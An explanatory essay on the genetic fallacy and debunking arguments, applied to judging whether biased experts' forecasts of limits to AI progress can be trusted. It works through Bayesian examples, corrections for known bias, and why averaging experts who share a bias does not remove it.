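Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim merely by its origin. When Western countries considered banning smoking in public, the tobacco industry pointed out that Nazi Germany had done so first, according to *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. German scientists of that period were also among the first to link smoking to cancer, but smoking causes cancer regardless of who discovered the link.

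The origin of a belief can still matter. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines attempts to undermine moral beliefs by explaining how they evolved. He describes a general form of argument with two premises:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process is "off track", which means that it doesn't follow the truth.

Therefore, the person isn't justified in holding the belief.

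If someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin, the toss explains the belief but clearly has nothing to do with whether it is true. The same argument against the grandmaster's forecast would have to assume that her own rating explains the forecast and that her rating has nothing to do with how well programs can play.

To establish the first premise, critics need to show that the grandmaster would have named the same limit even if the evidence had pointed elsewhere, as a doting mother would admire her son whatever he did. Showing that her skill had some influence is not enough. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have studied physics if he had been more musical, which doesn't cast doubt on relativity. The grandmaster may have studied chess programs only because she was good at chess, which would explain why she has an opinion about their limit but not why she has that particular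 opinion. She may also have started from vanity and found good reasons later.

The second premise can fail because the cause of a belief may also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because* (White, 2010), the philosopher Roger White says he believes a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports his belief. Likewise, if the grandmaster's skill lets her see that programs already play certain endgames perfectly, it could both explain and justify a forecast that they won't get better at those endgames.

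Even if both premises are true, they don't show that the belief is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, uses the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. It is right half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy gives us no reason to believe the opposite. We would have such a reason only if the belief came from a method that produces false beliefs more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such methods are rare. One of his examples is a teenager who is determined to disbelieve everything their parents believe.

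A forecaster who names an exact level will usually be wrong, because there are many levels to choose from. If the limit is equally likely to be at any of 20 levels, a player who names her own has a 5% chance of being right. But that level had a 5% chance before she named it, so learning how she chose it doesn't make it any less likely.

### How much an expert's word should change our estimate

When we rely on an expert's forecast, we assume she made it because she has seen signs that it is true. Klement argues that a critic may answer this kind of reasoning by offering a better explanation for the belief. We can calculate how much such an explanation should change our confidence in the forecast.

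Say we start with a 30% chance that AI's limit on some task lies near the best human performance. This estimate should come from facts about the task, such as how much irreducible error it has. Then a leading expert says that the limit is there. If a is the chance that she would say so when it is true, and b is the chance that she would say so when it is false, our new estimate should be

0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b).

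In 100 such cases, the limit would be near the level of the best humans in 30. An expert with a = 0.8 would predict a limit near that level in 24 of those 30 cases. If b = 0.2, she would also predict it in 14 of the other 70. She would therefore be right in 24 of the 38 cases where she makes that prediction, or 63%.

| Expert | a | b | Cases where she predicts the limit | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
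| Follows the evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 38 | 63% |
| Partly biased | 0.8 | 0.5 | 59 | 41% |
| Equally likely to say so either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 | 30% |

A partial bias makes her forecast weaker evidence, and if she is equally likely to predict the limit whether or not it exists, her forecast is no evidence at all. Someone who believed her and then learned this should go from 63% back to 30%, the same estimate as someone who had never heard her forecast. They have only lost a reason to expect the limit, though such a large drop can feel like evidence that AI will surpass people.

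The expert's forecast would lower our estimate below 30% only if she were more likely to predict the limit when it doesn't exist than when it does. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, the estimate falls to 18%. This could happen if experts insisted on a limit mainly when they felt threatened, and felt threatened mainly when AI was about to overtake them. A critic would need separate evidence that experts behave this way.

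The 41% estimate also applies when we only suspect a bias. Suppose there is an even chance that the expert follows the evidence or that she is just as likely to predict the limit whether or not it exists. Then b is halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.5.

A known bias can also make an expert more convincing when she contradicts it. Suppose a biased expert predicts a human-level limit 95% of the time when there is one and 50% of the time when there isn't. If we start out thinking a limit has a 30% chance of existing, her prediction of one should raise our estimate to only 45%. But if she predicts that AI will surpass the best humans, our estimate should fall to 4%, compared with 10% if the expert who follows the evidence makes the same prediction.

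An unbiased expert's forecast can be worthless too, because of how we came to hear it. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a wise juror may discount an expert witness because a lawyer chose the witness to support one side. If a journalist keeps phoning experts until one predicts a limit, the article will almost certainly contain such a prediction whether or not the limit exists.

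### Whether the charge works against everyone

People who build AI or invest in it also have an interest in the answer. If we can dismiss anyone by pointing to such an interest, the charge of bias may seem useless.

But both sides could be biased, and Kahane accepts that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. If an investor would predict unlimited progress 90% of the time, whatever the truth, that prediction also leaves our estimate at 30%. We would then have to rely on evidence about the task and the machines.

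The charge of bias is also better supported against some forecasters than others. A financial interest gives us a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show that the forecast was affected. Ballantyne criticises two common shortcuts. In one, people assume that they are right and conclude that an equally well-informed opponent must be biased. An AI developer reasons this way if he says that AI will obviously surpass lawyers, so a lawyer who disagrees must be protecting her job. This reasoning would let him dismiss anyone who disagrees with him, including people who know more than he does.

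The other shortcut is to trust one's own impartiality and conclude that the other side must be biased. Psychologists have found that people look for their own biases by examining their thoughts, where biases usually leave no trace, but judge other people by their behaviour. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw self-interest as a bigger influence on him than did students who agreed with it.

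Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small plane at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning without her noticing. She shouldn't trust her fuel calculations until an instrument shows she has enough oxygen. For critics of expert forecasts, the equivalent check would be to give AI developers and lawyers the same survey and examine both groups' signed errors.

Pointing to something known to distort judgement is more reasonable. If a man at a music contest says that Aksel played best, we can discount his opinion once we learn that he is Aksel's father. But Ballantyne argues that if the man is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, being Aksel's father is no longer enough to show that he is biased. Similarly, a radiologist's job is a weaker reason to dismiss her forecast if she has a long record of accurate forecasts about AI in radiology.

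### Arguments and inside knowledge

If a forecaster gives an argument, we have to answer it even if the forecaster is biased. Chaos limits weather forecasts whether the person explaining it is a meteorologist protecting his job or a salesman for an AI company. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor had a personal reason to believe that AI can't forecast elections much better than people, we would still have to estimate the irreducible error in election forecasts to judge their claim.

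Kahane distinguishes between whether a particular person is justified in believing a claim and whether anyone could be. Proof of bias may show that a forecaster's belief is unjustified without showing that no one could justifiably hold it. He also thinks debunking matters most when people have run out of reasons and have only an intuition. Kasparov said that no machine would beat him because machines lack imagination, but he gave no way to test whether winning required imagination. If his own style of play explained that belief, his forecast would have little support left.

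Bias still matters when we have to take part of an argument on trust. A legal translator might argue that AI will never handle contracts because it keeps making a certain mistake. We can check whether current systems make that mistake. But if she adds that in her experience such mistakes never go away, we are relying on her judgement, and a bias would be a reason to discount it. She may also have left out arguments on the other side, so we should look for those ourselves.

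Another worry is that discounting experts' forecasts throws away what they know, and ignoring the forecasts completely often would. A partly biased expert can be more useful than an unbiased outsider who knows very little. Suppose an outsider predicts a human-level limit 55% of the time when there is one and 45% of the time when there isn't. The outsider's prediction of a limit raises our estimate of its probability from 30% to only 34%, while the partly biased expert's raises it to 41%.

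We can also use the expert's observations without accepting her conclusion. If the translator lists the clauses that AI gets wrong, researchers can measure how quickly those errors are disappearing and base the forecast on that rate instead of her expectations.

### Correcting a biased forecast

If we know the direction and size of a bias, we can correct for it. Suppose lawyers' forecasts about legal tasks have been four years too late on average. If they now say that AI will master a task in 2040, the corrected forecast is 2036. Subtracting four years removes only the average error, so if outcomes typically differ from corrected forecasts by six years, the 2036 forecast is still that uncertain. The correction also assumes that the lawyers still forecast the same way. If they have read about their record and already moved their date earlier, we would be correcting for the same bias twice.

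Probabilities need a different correction. If AI succeeded at 35% of the tasks that lawyers had given it a 20% chance of completing, we can treat their next 20% forecast as 35%, provided that the new task is similar to the earlier ones and there were enough of them.

When forecasters base a predicted limit partly on their own skill, the correction depends on how much weight they give that skill. Suppose experiments show that players' predicted limits are a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on their own rating and 20% on the limit their evidence supports. A player rated 2,000 predicts a limit of 2,200. Her own rating contributes 1,600 points. The other 600 points are 20% of the limit her evidence supports, so that limit is 3,000.

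This correction greatly magnifies small errors. If she meant 2,180 but rounded it to 2,200, her evidence supported a limit of 2,900 rather than 3,000. And if she gave her own rating all the weight, we can't recover any information about the limit from her forecast.

We often know the direction of a bias but not its size. If the lawyers' forecast is between zero and eight years too late, with every value equally likely, we should still subtract four years. The typical error rises only from 6 years to about 6.4, because independent errors partly offset each other. If we don't know the direction either, and the forecast could be anywhere from eight years too early to eight years too late, we should leave the date at 2040 and raise the typical error to about 7.6 years.

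Some parts of a forecast may not need correcting. Suppose a lawyer predicts that AI will master contract drafting in 2034 and courtroom argument in 2040. If her bias adds the same number of years to both dates, it doesn't change the six-year gap between them, however large the bias is.

### Why asking more experts may not help

Averaging many forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person, because forecasts that are too early offset those that are too late, but it doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. Suppose lawyers' forecasts are five years too late on average, and individual forecasts vary around that average by ten years. The table shows how the error in the average forecast changes as we ask more lawyers.

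| Number of lawyers | Typical error of their average | 95% margin of error that ignores the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 years | ±20 years |
| 25 | 5.4 years | ±4 years |
| 100 | 5.1 years | ±2 years |
| 10,000 | 5.0 years | ±0.2 years |

The average forecast is always at least about five years off, even when the margin of error is smaller than that. A survey of 100 lawyers would report a date with a margin of error of two years, but the date would probably be off by more than that. Using the median wouldn't help, because a shared bias moves the median too.

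If people put the limit at their own level, the average also depends on who takes part. If every chess player names their own rating as the limit for chess programs, a panel of grandmasters with an average rating of 2,550 will give an average limit of 2,550, and a panel of club players might give 1,600, regardless of how strong the programs can get.

Agreement among experts can be misleading for the same reason. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that if we would all have some attitude even if it weren't justified, our sharing it is no reason to think it is justified.

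Suppose five experts all predict a human-level limit, and we start again from a 30% estimate that the limit exists. A biased expert is equally likely to predict the limit whether or not it exists. If each expert independently has an even chance of being biased, their agreement raises our estimate to 82%. But if there is an even chance that their whole profession is biased, their agreement raises it to only about 46%. Adding more experts from the same profession would not raise it further, because their agreement can't rule out that they are all biased.

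Averaging forecasts from groups with opposite biases can reduce the overall bias. If lawyers' forecasts are five years too late and AI developers' are three years too early, an equally weighted average will be one year too late. Giving the lawyers three eighths of the weight and the developers five eighths would cancel the biases. But choosing those weights requires knowing the size of both biases, and if we know that, we can correct each group's forecasts directly.
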